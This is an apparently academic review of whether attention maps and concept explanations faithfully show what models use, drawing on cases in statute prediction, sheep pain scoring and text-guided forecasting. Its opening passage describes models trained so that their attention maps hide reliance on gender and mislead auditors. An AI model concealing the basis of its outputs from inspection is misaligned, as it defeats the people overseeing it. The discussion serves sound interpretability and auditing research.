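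The manipulation did not work on every task. In a sentiment task, every word of the film review was forbidden, which left only an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia for the model to attend to without penalty. The strongest penalty cut attention on the review from 48.4% to 8.7%, but accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. Hiding the use of a few pronouns is probably easier than hiding the use of all the words that express praise or complaint. In a user study, however, the manipulated maps convinced participants that a gender-biased model was not using gender.

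After these four papers, it is a weak objection that other attention weights would give the same output, because a model's own weights may still describe what it did. Three objections still stand after the reply. First, attention agrees poorly with gradients and with deletion, at least in recurrent models. Second, the items with the most weight often don't decide the class, which Serrano and Smith showed with the weights the models had actually learned. Third, a complete model can be accurate while its attention map points away from the words it uses. None of the papers shows how often ordinary training produces such a model, since the rival models and the deceptive models both needed a special training objective. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment therefore has more reason to worry about such models than a developer debugging her own forecaster.

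### What a transformer adds to the problem

In a transformer, the length of a token's value vector corresponds to the 2 and 8 in the example. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore consider the vectors' lengths as well as the weights. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists this as one fix for problems with raw attention weights. Multiplying a weight by the length of its vector would expose the trick with the value of 80. It wouldn't show whether later layers use that vector, since a long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect them.

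Vector length also matters because an attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when no word in the guidance text is relevant to the head. The head can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, such as a full stop, and so add almost nothing to the output. The map then shows the full stop in black, which a reader could mistake for a sign that punctuation affects the prediction.

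Stacked layers also make attention maps harder to interpret, because each layer mixes information from the tokens again. Suppose the text is "Tomorrow is not a holiday", and the last layer puts a weight of 0.9 on the position of "holiday" and 0.1 on the position of "not". If the previous layer had filled the "holiday" position with 70% of "not" and 30% of "holiday", the last layer's map would highlight "holiday" even though most of the information came from "not".

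Many maps also average the heads of a layer. If one head puts 0.9 on "holiday" and another puts 0.1, the average of 0.5 describes neither. The average also counts heads that hardly matter equally with the rest. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer for text, one at a time, and most of the removals made little difference to performance.

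### Attention rollout and relevance propagation

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, deals with the mixing. It multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers, so that each word gets credit for every path by which it could have reached the output. In the example, if the position of "not" had kept only its own content, "not" would get

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.7=0.73$$

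and "holiday" the remaining 0.27. The last layer's map is nearly reversed.

Rollout still uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for differences in the lengths of the value vectors. It also usually averages the heads, because it needs a single matrix per layer. For the control-room forecaster whose forecasts don't depend on the wording of its sentence, rollout would produce a map that looks as convincing as the original.

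Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's score among that unit's inputs, typically in proportion to what each contributed, so that the total stays the same. In the three-token example, the output of 3.2 splits into 1.2, 0.4 and 1.6, so token 3 gets the largest share. The method therefore accounts for the values and the later layers, both of which rollout leaves out. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) describes a series of versions for transformers, including one that combines the propagation with attention gradients and one that first masks uninformative heads.

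However, the shares depend on which rule is chosen for dividing the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explanation methods to such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A propagation map takes in more of the computation than an attention map, but it still needs an intervention test.

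### Attention as one ingredient

Much recent work no longer treats the weights alone as an explanation. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, say that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and average the products over all heads and layers. In the three-token example, the gradient with respect to a weight is the token's value, so the products are again 1.2, 0.4 and 1.6.

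Eggen and colleagues then turn the products into Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible group. In the first of their three versions, a group's payoff is the sum of its members' products, so each token's Shapley value is just the product it started with. A second method in the paper combines attention with vectors that represent human concepts. They conclude from tests on standard benchmarks that attention weights can be useful in both kinds of explanation.

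Multiplying by the gradient would not rescue the control-room map, though. In that model, every token has the same value vector, so the gradient with respect to each weight is the same number. If that number is positive, the products are proportional to the original weights, and "holiday" still gets 82% of the shading. It helps to take the gradient one step earlier, at the score $s_t$ that goes into the softmax. With $g$ for the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to the weighted average $\tilde v$,

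$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_t}=\alpha_t\, g^\top (v_t-\tilde v),$$

which is zero for every token when all the value vectors are equal. This version would correctly leave the sentence unshaded.

Mihaila trains a small network to turn attention weights into importance scores. For each token, the network receives 24 weights from BERT's last layer, one for each direction of attention between that token and BERT's special classification token in each of 12 heads. It is trained on words that people, or in some datasets a language model, marked as the reason for a label. On three tasks not used in training, its agreement with human markings (F1) was between 0.398 and 0.473, compared with 0.350 to 0.396 for the best of 13 other methods.

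These scores measure plausibility, which is the standard Mihaila prefers for high-stakes uses. But a network that learns to highlight what people would highlight can make a bad model, such as the control-room forecaster, look sensible.

### Deleting sentences from court cases

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) tested its attention-based explanations by intervention. The model reads the description of a court case and predicts which statutes apply. It encodes each sentence separately as a vector, and each statute has its own three attention heads over the sentences. The explanation for a predicted statute is the most heavily weighted sentence from each head, which gives one to three sentences because heads can have the same top sentence.

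The design avoids some of the problems described above because the sentences don't exchange information before the attention layer, so each weight applies only to the sentence at that position. Pawar and colleagues also replaced all numbers in the text with a fixed character, because many descriptions named the section of the law that the model was supposed to predict.

For every prediction, they then checked whether the model still predicted the statute after they deleted the explanation sentences, and whether it did when given only those sentences.

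| Dataset | Predictions tested | Statute lost after deletion | Statute kept with only these sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 sections of the penal code | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

For the Indian cases, 43.0% looks substantial, since it comes from deleting at most three sentences out of an average of 57. For the European cases, the model usually reached the same result without the sentences meant to explain it. Pawar and colleagues suspect that these descriptions are long and repetitive, which fits Serrano and Smith's finding that evidence is often spread over a text. If so, the highlighted sentences could be good examples of what the model relies on, but a lawyer would be wrong to think that the prediction would change without them.

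Pawar and colleagues report no comparison with random sentences, which is needed to interpret both columns. If deleting three random sentences made the model stop predicting the statute in 2% of the Indian cases, 43.0% would be strong evidence for claim 3. If it did so in 35%, choosing sentences by attention weight would have added little. The 90.2% is even harder to judge because the model may predict the common articles from almost any few sentences. It had only ten articles to choose from, and its training counted each applicable article three times as heavily as an inapplicable one.

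### When deletion breaks the input

Tests like these face a standard objection, which Mihaila applies to text. Deleting a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response may then reflect the damage rather than the word's importance. For example, deleting "holiday" from "Tomorrow is a public holiday" leaves a sentence no one would type in a control room. If the forecast then becomes erratic, we learn little about how the model uses "holiday" in ordinary sentences.

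Erasing inside the model can cause the same problem. The result depends heavily on the method of removal in the three-token example, where the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the original output is 3.2.

| Method of removal | Output without token 1 | Output without token 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the token's value to 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Drop the token and rescale the other weights | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Replace its value with an average value of 4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

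Setting values to zero makes token 3 more important than token 1, because removing token 3 shifts the output by 1.6 and removing token 1 shifts it by 1.2. The other two methods put token 1 first. Zeroing token 3 also gives an output of 1.6, which no weighted average of 2, 2 and 8 could produce, so later layers would receive a number that never occurred in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights for this reason. Kadem and Zheng describe the third method, replacement with an average, as applied to whole attention heads and consider it a partial remedy.

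For words in a sentence, the natural counterpart is to put in another word. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of doing so. One draws the replacement from a reference distribution without looking at the rest of the input:

$$\mathbb E\left[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\right],$$

where $f$ is the model, $S$ is the part of the input that stays and $X'_{\bar S}$ is the random replacement for the rest. This can still produce nonsense, such as "Tomorrow is a public seventeen". The other draws only from inputs that fit what remains:

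$$\mathbb E\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

Replacing the deleted word with a likely one keeps the sentence natural, but after "Tomorrow is a public", the most likely word in a control room is "holiday". The test would then often restore the deleted word and show no change in the prediction. A whole new sentence with a different meaning, such as "Tomorrow is an ordinary working day", is natural and doesn't restore the word, but it no longer isolates the effect of a single word.

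A remedy that takes more computation is to retrain the model on texts with the words removed, so that shortened inputs resemble its training data. This measures how much information the words carried for the task. But the retrained model is a different model, and it may have learned to rely on other words in place of the missing ones.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Kadem and Zheng point out that when two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant unless researchers remove them together. Deleting groups of items, as Serrano and Smith did, reduces this risk.

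For the statute model, this objection applies less to the deletion test than to the test that keeps only the highlighted sentences. A 57-sentence case description still reads like a case description after three sentences are removed, so the deletion test is fairly natural. An input of only one to three sentences is much less like the training data, and the 70.9% and 90.2% come from such inputs. Deleting or keeping the same number of random sentences would be a useful control, because it would make the input just as short and just as odd. Any remaining difference between random and highlighted sentences would then be due to which sentences the attention weights had picked out.

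## A sheep-pain model whose attention map misled

An attention map can look right and still fail a deletion test completely. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) found this in their own model, which estimates a sheep's pain from a photograph of its face. They based the model on the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale (SPFES), which trained observers use to score the eyes, ears and nose. They wanted its explanations to use the scale's terms because a stockperson deciding whether to call a vet needs to know which part of the face looks abnormal.

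The photographs come from a dataset that Noor, Almeida and colleagues compiled from existing image collections for *Sheep Facial Pain Assessment Under Weighted Graph Neural Networks* (2025). They drew boxes around the parts of each face and gave each box a state, such as "ear flat" or "eye partly closed". Each state has a pain level from 0 to 2. In the 2026 study, an image's pain label is the highest level among its boxes, which gives 334 images with no pain, 126 with moderate pain and 24 with severe pain. The label therefore records how someone scored the face, and the 2025 paper reports no measure of agreement between annotators.

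### Twelve phrases and a gate

The model's image encoder turns each eye, ear or nose $i$ into a vector $h_i$. A text encoder that stays fixed during training turns 12 clinical descriptors, four each for eyes, ears and noses, into vectors $t_c$. The descriptors include phrases such as "orbital tightening around the eye" and a relaxed reference phrase for each region type. They are the same for every photograph, so they can add information about a particular animal only through the attention weights, if those weights reflect which phrases fit its face.

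Each region supplies a query, and the descriptors supply the keys and values. A fixed mask lets an eye attend only to the eye phrases, and likewise for ears and noses. The model then computes

$$u_i=\sum_c \alpha_{ic}W_v t_c,\qquad \gamma_i=\sigma\bigl(W_g[h_i;u_i]\bigr),\qquad z_i=h_i+\gamma_i\odot u_i .$$

Here $u_i$ is the weighted average of the phrases' value vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate $\gamma_i$ consists of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of $u_i$ joins the appearance vector. The model then passes information between the regions through a small graph, averages the regions' vectors, and computes a logit (a raw score) for each of the three pain levels.

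Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán reasoned that training would push the gate towards zero if the phrases were useless. They therefore describe the gate values as a "direct measurement" of how much the model relies on the clinical vocabulary.

### A good-looking map and a logit that barely moved

The usual signs suggested that the model worked. Its attention map matched eyes with eye phrases, ears with ear phrases and noses with nose phrases. The gate stayed open, with a mean of 0.411 and many values near 0.5. The software also generated fluent sentences that named clinical cues.

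Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed one descriptor at a time from one region at a time and ran the model again. They measured

$$a_{ic}=s-s_{-ic},$$

where $s$ is the logit of the class that the full model predicts, and $s_{-ic}$ is the logit of that same class once region $i$ can no longer attend to phrase $c$. A positive $a_{ic}$ means that the descriptor supported the prediction. The typical change was about 0.0001, while the logits themselves were between about 1 and 10. A change of 0.0001 in one logit can shift the predicted probability by at most 0.000025.

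They also checked whether the descriptor with the largest attribution $a_{ic}$ at least pointed the right way, for example a phrase about tension when the model predicted pain. It did in 28 of 86 regions, or 32.6%. (Their abstract and conclusion attribute this figure to the most-attended descriptor, which is a different quantity.)

They call 32.6% worse than chance, but that assumes chance is 50%. If each region type has one relaxed phrase and three phrases about pain, as their description suggests, a phrase picked at random matches a pain-free prediction a quarter of the time and a painful one three-quarters of the time. If 70% of the regions are on images predicted pain-free, random picking would match 40% of the time overall, and if 90% are, it would match 30% of the time. The observed rate is therefore about what random picking would give, as one would expect when all the effects are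 around 0.0001 and the ranking is close to arbitrary.

### Why the map looked ordered

The tidy blocks in the map came from the mask, which the designers had fixed in advance. It prevents attention from an eye to an ear phrase, so the blocks appear whatever the model has learned. Only the weights inside a block can reflect the individual animal, and these were all close to 0.25, an even split among four phrases.

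Suppose that, in one entry of the vector, the four phrases have the values 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00. With weights of 0.25 each, the average is 1.000. Another sheep might have the weights 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.25, and the average would be 1.0001. So the phrases add practically the same number for every animal. Dropping the second phrase and rescaling the other weights gives

$$\frac{1.00+0.99+1.00}{3}=0.997,$$

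which is hardly a change either.

The example needs similar values as well as similar weights. Four values of 0, 0, 0 and 4 also average 1, but dropping the last one takes the average to 0. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán blame the near-uniform weights. These explain why every sheep gets almost the same vector, but they don't fully explain why deleting a phrase has so little effect. The value vectors must also be similar, or later layers must barely respond to them. The paper doesn't report which, though four short phrases about the same body part may well have similar vectors. The model also averages over an image's regions, which dilutes a change in one region, but only by a factor of about four, since each image has about four annotated regions.

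The open gate has a similar explanation. If the phrase vector is nearly constant, later layers can adjust for it, so letting it through does no harm and training does not push the gate closed. Because $\sigma$ returns 0.5 when its input is zero, many values near 0.5 could also mean that training hardly changed the gate from its starting point.

A model's fixed structure is easy to mistake for something it learned. A month earlier, Noor, Almeida and Daoudi (2026) presented a model that uses attention between the ears, eyes and nose in *3D Weighted Geometric Graph Neural Networks for Sheep Facial Pain Assessment*. Averaged over 20 test images, the attention weights between eyes and ears and between eyes and nose were all 1.0, and the ears and nose had no active connection. They interpret this as matching the clinical observation that eye expressions occur together with signs of pain in the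 ears and nose.

But by the paper's formula, each part's weights over its neighbours add up to 1. A preset rule based on distance and pain level determines which parts count as neighbours. If the nose's only neighbour is the eyes, the weight between them is 1.0 whatever the model has learned, and the same applies to the ears. The eyes have two neighbours, whose weights couldn't both be 1.0 under this formula, so the published map doesn't quite match the published equation.

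### Could single deletions miss something?

Deleting one component at a time can miss redundant components, as Kadem and Zheng pointed out for attention heads. The model may use the eye vocabulary but produce nearly the same output with any three of the four phrases as with all four. In the example, deleting one phrase moved the average by 0.003, while deleting all four would remove the whole contribution of 1.000. Because the map ranks individual phrases, the single deletions still refute claim 3, that the highlighted phrases are the ones the output depends on, but they can't show that the whole text pathway has no effect.

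Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also trained versions of the model without the text pathway, and versions without the graph. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement with the labels and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A model that always answers "no pain" is right for 69% of these images but has a kappa of 0.

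| Kappa (mean of five test folds) | With descriptors | Without descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| With graph | 0.578 | 0.595 |
| Without graph | 0.628 | 0.609 |

Removing the descriptors raised kappa by 0.017 with the graph in place and lowered it by 0.019 without the graph. The standard deviations across folds were between 0.046 and 0.084, so neither difference means much. The experiment doesn't support claim 1, that the text improves accuracy. It also doesn't support Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán's statement that every component they added made agreement worse, because the descriptors seem to help slightly without the graph.

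The paper's text states twice that removing the cross-attention lowers kappa by 0.010, but this table shows kappa rising from 0.578 to 0.595. Either change would be too small to matter here.

These versions are also retrained models, so they don't show how the original model used the phrases. Removing $u_i$ from the original model without retraining would give a result that is hard to interpret, because the output could change even if the clinical meaning of the phrases played no role. The gate depends on the appearance vector, so even a constant $u_i$ adds something that varies with the picture. The phrase vector also differs between eyes, ears and noses, so later layers may use it to identify the part of the face.

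A better test would keep the original model and change all the phrases at once, for example by replacing them with unrelated sentences or by swapping the relaxed and painful descriptions. If the predictions stayed the same, claim 2, that the output depends on the text's content, would fail for the phrases as a group. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán don't report such a test. Because the attention is so flat, I would be surprised if the wording mattered, but the published experiments don't quite prove that it doesn't.

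### Forcing the decision through named states

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán attribute the failure to the model's design. The classifier receives the appearance vector $h_i$ regardless of what the phrases contribute, so the model can learn to make predictions without using the phrases. The researchers therefore removed this direct path and built a concept bottleneck, which computes the final prediction only from scores for named concepts.

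*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea in its current form. One network turns the input into concept scores, and another turns those scores into the prediction. On knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On bird photographs, the best one misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Users can also correct a concept score and see the prediction change. Replacing two concepts per x-ray with their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

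The sheep version has eight concepts: ear flat, rotated or flipped, eye open or partly closed, and nose in a shallow U, shallow V or extended V. The model compares each region with the phrases for its own type and produces scores $p_{im}$ that add up to 1. For each state, it keeps the highest score among the image's regions, so that a healthy ear can't dilute the evidence from an affected one. A linear layer then computes the three logits from these eight numbers alone:

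$$z_m=\max_i p_{im},\qquad \ell=W_c z+b .$$

During training, the model also gets the annotated state of each region and pays a penalty for scoring it wrongly.

The bottleneck reached a kappa of 0.524, compared with 0.578 for the attention model and 0.609 for an image encoder with neither graph nor text. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán treat this difference, about 0.05 to 0.09, as a measure of the performance given up for interpretability. The estimate is rough because the bottleneck's kappa had a standard deviation of 0.077 across folds.

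They say some loss of performance was to be expected when the model must decide from eight numbers. But in this dataset the label is the highest level among the true states, so those states determine it completely, and a linear layer could compute it from them without error. The loss must therefore come from mistakes in recognising the states or from how the model was trained, and better recognition might remove it.

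### A concept can drive the output under the wrong name

In the most informative experiment, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán kept the bottleneck but removed the penalty for wrong states. Kappa hardly changed, at 0.528, but concept accuracy, the share of regions given the right state, fell from 0.801 to 0.109.

That is far worse than guessing, since a random choice among a region's two or three states would be right more than a third of the time. A model that called every eye partly closed, every ear rotated and every nose a shallow V would be right in 11.3% of regions. So the names were mostly attached to the wrong states, but this did not make the pain predictions worse.

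The algebra shows why. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the eight scores, so that the score for open eyes appears under "eye partly closed". If the final layer shuffles its weights to match, then

$$(W_cP^{-1})(Pz)=W_cz,$$

and every prediction stays the same. The pain labels can't tell the two versions apart. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán had hoped that the unchanging text vectors would hold the names in place. But the model passes each region through a trained projection before comparing it with the phrases, and this projection can put open eyes next to the phrase for partly closed ones.

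An intervention test would not catch the problem. Raising the "eye partly closed" score would change the prediction because the classifier uses that score. This would show that the explanation is faithful about which concept is in use. Checking that the concept matches its name falls under claim 4, that the model uses words in the sense experts give them, and requires labels for the concepts themselves.

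### How well the trained names hold up

With the state labels, concept accuracy was 0.801, lower than the 0.869 that a model would score by always naming the most common state of each region type. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán argue that this comparison is misleading, because their model gives up a little accuracy on common states to detect the rare ones that indicate pain. It found 52.5% of rotated ears, 32.4% of flipped ears and 58.7% of partly closed eyes, while always naming the most common state would find none of them.

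Their figures for each state can be combined by region type, and the result suggests a different explanation.

| Region type | Annotated regions | Model correct | Commonest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 876 | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Eyes | 733 | 92.0% | 85.8% |
| Nose | 332 | 25.6% | 89.2% |
| All | 1,941 | 80.1% | 86.9% |

On ears and eyes, the model beats the baseline and also finds many of the rare states, so finding them did not lower its score there. The whole shortfall comes from the nose, and the low overall score therefore reflects a real fault.

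Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán recommend reporting the recall of each state (the share of true cases found) next to its frequency. This is better than one pooled figure, but it can still make a model look better than it is. They count the shallow-V nose as a success because its recall of 37.1% is 3.5 times its frequency, but guessing at random among three nose states would find 33% of cases. Readers also need precision, the share of the model's classifications that are right. The published figures imply that the model classified about 77 eyes as partly closed and that 61 of them were, which is solid evidence that the eye score tracks the eye state.

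The classifier's weights also rank the ear and eye states correctly by severity, although the penalty for wrong states contains no information about severity. This is a useful check but not much of a discovery, because the image labels already contain that order. An image with a flipped ear counts as severe by definition.

### A tense nose that counts as "no pain"

The extended V is the most severe nose state on the scale, and it occurs once in the 1,941 annotated regions. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán examined 12 test images with 11 visible noses. The model scored six of these noses as an extended V, although the annotators had marked all six as a relaxed shallow U. The model predicted that all six images were pain-free, and the extended-V score contributed to that prediction. One generated explanation includes both the phrase "a strongly tense sheep muzzle" and the conclusion that the animal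 is in no pain.

They identify this as concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that the concept itself doesn't. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal condition for leakage about the task:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity carries about another. The score $\hat C_i$ carries more information about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. The true presence of an extended V can carry almost no information about the labels, because the dataset contains only one extended V.

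Leakage can occur even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network used only these two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. It was right 69% of the time, when the true concepts would allow only 50%. A score between 0 and 1 also reflects how much a digit resembles a 4, which varies from digit to digit.

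Training the concepts and the final prediction together makes leakage more likely. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on knee x-rays, each with a single concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while predictors given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models must have passed information beyond the concept itself through its score. The sheep bottleneck also learns its states and its pain predictions together.

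Six noses are a small sample. About 69% of the images are pain-free, so six random images would all be pain-free about one time in nine. The classifier's weights are better evidence. The extended V has the largest average weight towards "no pain" of any state, at +0.619 over the five folds.

Leakage also undermines the main practical benefit of a bottleneck, that users can correct it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that such corrections can lower a leaky model's accuracy. In one of the sheep examples, the extended V contributes +0.306 towards "no pain", which at the average weight means a score of about 0.5. Suppose a stockperson sees that the nose is relaxed and moves this score to the shallow U, whose weight towards "no pain" is −0.257. The "no pain" logit falls by about 0.44 and the "moderate" logit rises by about 0.38. Because the model had predicted "no pain"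 with only 47% confidence, this correct edit would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán attribute the nose problem to the lack of examples rather than the architecture. Their own results cast some doubt on this. Without the graph, but with the same number of examples, the bottleneck's concept accuracy rose to 0.911, though its kappa fell to 0.446. Even if that version got every ear and eye right, it must have named about 160 of the 332 noses correctly to reach that accuracy, compared with 85 for the main version.

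They explain the higher concept accuracy by saying that the graph mixes neighbouring regions, so the score for an eye partly describes the rest of the face. More mixing should then have lowered concept accuracy, but a version with three rounds of mixing instead of one scored 0.913, so the cause remains unclear.

### Example panels and missing evidence

The paper's three example panels are unreliable as evidence because the text contradicts the caption on the first two and misdescribes the third. According to the text, the first panel shows a sheep in moderate pain that the model classified correctly because of a rotated ear and a partly closed eye, but according to the caption, the model predicted no pain for that sheep. The text describes only relaxed states in the second panel, while the caption lists an extended-V nose. In the third panel, the text calls the shallow U the most severe nose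 state, when it is the relaxed one.

If the caption is right about the first panel, the generated sentence is also faulty, because it mentions only wide-open eyes although the model scored one eye as partly closed. That score did count in the calculation, so the bottleneck worked as designed, but a stockperson reading the sentence would miss the only sign of pain the model found.

The study can't support conclusions about severe pain. It has 24 severe images, about five per fold, and the model doesn't recognise them reliably. At least 23 of them must show a flipped ear, because the only other severe state occurs once, so "severe pain" in this dataset is nearly equivalent to "flipped ear".

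The paper is a preprint. All its images come from one dataset of close-range photographs, so nobody knows whether the results hold for other breeds, farms or cameras. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also didn't have stockpeople or vets use the explanations. They call this the most important gap between their work and a validated claim of trustworthiness, and it leaves claims 5 and 6 untested for both models.

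## Forecasting models that gain from text without reading it

The sheep model's descriptors made no clear difference to its accuracy. Many papers on text-guided forecasting do report a gain and treat it as evidence that the model uses the text's meaning. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked this for three published systems in *Semantics or Structure?*. They found that almost any other text gave the same average error, and traced the gain in two of the systems to a column of numbers that comes with the text.

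### What the off switch leaves open

Researchers usually run a model with its text branch on, run it again with the branch off, and attribute the difference in error to the text. Users can make the same comparison with MulTiCast's switches.

Comparing accuracy with the text switched on and off can support claim 1, that the text pathway improves accuracy, but not claim 2, that the output depends on the text's content. The control-room forecaster, which ignores the wording of its sentence, would also show a gain. If the switch turns off something besides the text, the comparison doesn't support claim 1 either.

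### Three ways to add text to a forecast

TATS, MM-TSFlib and AURORA were all tested by their developers on Time-MMD, a benchmark with nine domains such as energy, health and traffic. Each domain pairs a series of numbers with text from public reports for the same dates.

TATS adds the text to the forecasting network's input. GPT-2, an older language model, turns the text for each time step into a vector, a small network shrinks the vector, and TATS places the result next to the past numbers as extra channels, as if it were another measured series. MM-TSFlib uses the text to adjust the forecasting network's output. BERT encodes the text, a further layer produces one number per forecast step, and MM-TSFlib adds these numbers to the output. Both systems work with different forecasting networks, or "backbones", and the audit covered eight.

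AURORA is a pretrained model that forecasts new series without further training. BERT turns the text into token vectors, and a "distiller" compresses them into ten vectors. The numerical part of the model then queries these ten by cross-attention.

BERT and GPT-2 stay frozen in all three systems, which means that training doesn't change them.

### Five replacement texts

Sridhar and colleagues replaced the text in five ways and left the numbers unchanged. They used an empty string, the constant sentence "Time series data point.", real text from a random different row in the same domain, real text from another domain, and a sentence listing the future values the model was supposed to predict. They matched the text from another domain by date, so a climate series came with energy news from about the same time.

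They repeated every condition for nine domains, four forecast horizons and three random seeds. That makes 108 runs per condition for AURORA and, with eight backbones, 864 for each of the other two. The table shows the change in mean squared error compared with the original text.

| Text | AURORA | MM-TSFlib | TATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| Constant sentence | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
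| Shuffled within domain | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| Other domain | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| Future values | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text branch switched off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.55% |

No text replacement changed the average error by more than 0.16%, but switching the text off raised the error of TATS by 7.55%. Someone who ran only the second test would have concluded that TATS benefits from its text.

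Sridhar and colleagues swapped AURORA's text at test time without retraining the model, but they retrained TATS and MM-TSFlib on each version of the text. For those two systems, models trained on correct text were no more accurate than models trained on wrong text. This result doesn't directly show how a model trained on the original text would respond if someone changed a sentence, but retraining does avoid the objection that the swapped text is unfamiliar to the model.

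The averages mostly reflect the Security domain, whose errors make up about 95% of the total. If the right text had halved AURORA's error in Health, the average would have moved by only 1%, and doubling its error in Economy would have moved it by 0.04%. The results for single domains are therefore better evidence than the averages.

The TATS results support the same conclusion. Nearly all the changes are 0.00%, and the largest is 1.24%. Such exact agreement after retraining suggests that the text barely affects the forecast, since even useless text would normally change the trained network a little. This follows from the design of at least one backbone. In its standard form, DLinear forecasts each channel only from that channel's own past, so extra text channels can't affect the forecast of the target series.

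MM-TSFlib's results vary more. In the Economy domain, the constant sentence raised the error by 10.9% with one backbone, and text from the wrong domain lowered it by 12.8% with another. An empty text raised the error with five backbones and lowered it with three. Because errors in this domain are tiny, this looks more like variation between training runs than use of the text, but there could still be small effects that the overall average would hide.

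### Half the forecast is a column of numbers

The released code of TATS computes its forecast as

$$\hat y=(1-w)\,f\bigl([x\,\|\,\psi(E)]\bigr)+w\,p,\qquad w=0.5 .$$

Here $f$ is the backbone, $x$ holds the past numbers and $\psi(E)$ holds the extra text channels. The last term, $p$, is "prior_history_avg", a numeric column in the Time-MMD benchmark files. It contains numeric predictions that a language model made from the past values of each series, and these are close to a running average. With $w=0.5$, this column makes up half of every TATS forecast. Sridhar and colleagues note that the formula in the TATS paper doesn't include $p$.

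MM-TSFlib uses the same column with a smaller weight:

$$\hat y=(1-w)\,f(x)+w\,\bigl(\mathrm{LN}(\bar\phi(T))+p\bigr),\qquad w=0.1 .$$

$\bar\phi(T)$ is the number computed from the text for each forecast step, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales these numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Apart from any learned rescaling, the text can therefore change the forecast's shape but not its average. For example, a sentence about a holiday couldn't lower the whole day's demand through this term.

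In both systems, one switch turns off the text and the column together, so the reported gain could come from either. The column could easily produce it, because averaging two forecasts usually helps. If two forecasts have errors of the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has the variance

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The full TATS system's error is about 7% lower than with everything switched off. Averaging two equally good forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.86 would give the same improvement without any text.

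To separate the two, Sridhar and colleagues tested three versions of the text, each with the column intact and with it set to zero. The table again shows the change in error from the original setup.

| Text | MM-TSFlib, column intact | MM-TSFlib, column zero | TATS, column intact | TATS, column zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00% | +1.52% | 0.00% | +20.16% |
| Empty | +0.05% | +1.62% | 0.00% | +20.17% |
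| Constant sentence | +0.16% | +1.63% | 0.00% | +20.16% |

Changing the text (moving down a column of the table) barely affects the error. Setting $p$ to zero raises the error whichever text the model gets.

The 20% for TATS exaggerates what the column contributes. Suppose the true value is 100, the backbone predicts 100 and the column holds 96. The blended forecast is 98. With the column at zero, it drops to 50, because the formula still gives the backbone only half the weight. Most of the added error comes from this halving, not from lost information. The models were retrained, so a backbone could in principle learn to double its output. Some apparently got closer to this than others, as the rise in error ranged from 4.5% to 49.9% depending on the backbone. Sridhar and colleagues therefore prefer the 7.55% from the off switch, which also sets $w$ to 0 and so restores the backbone's full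 weight.

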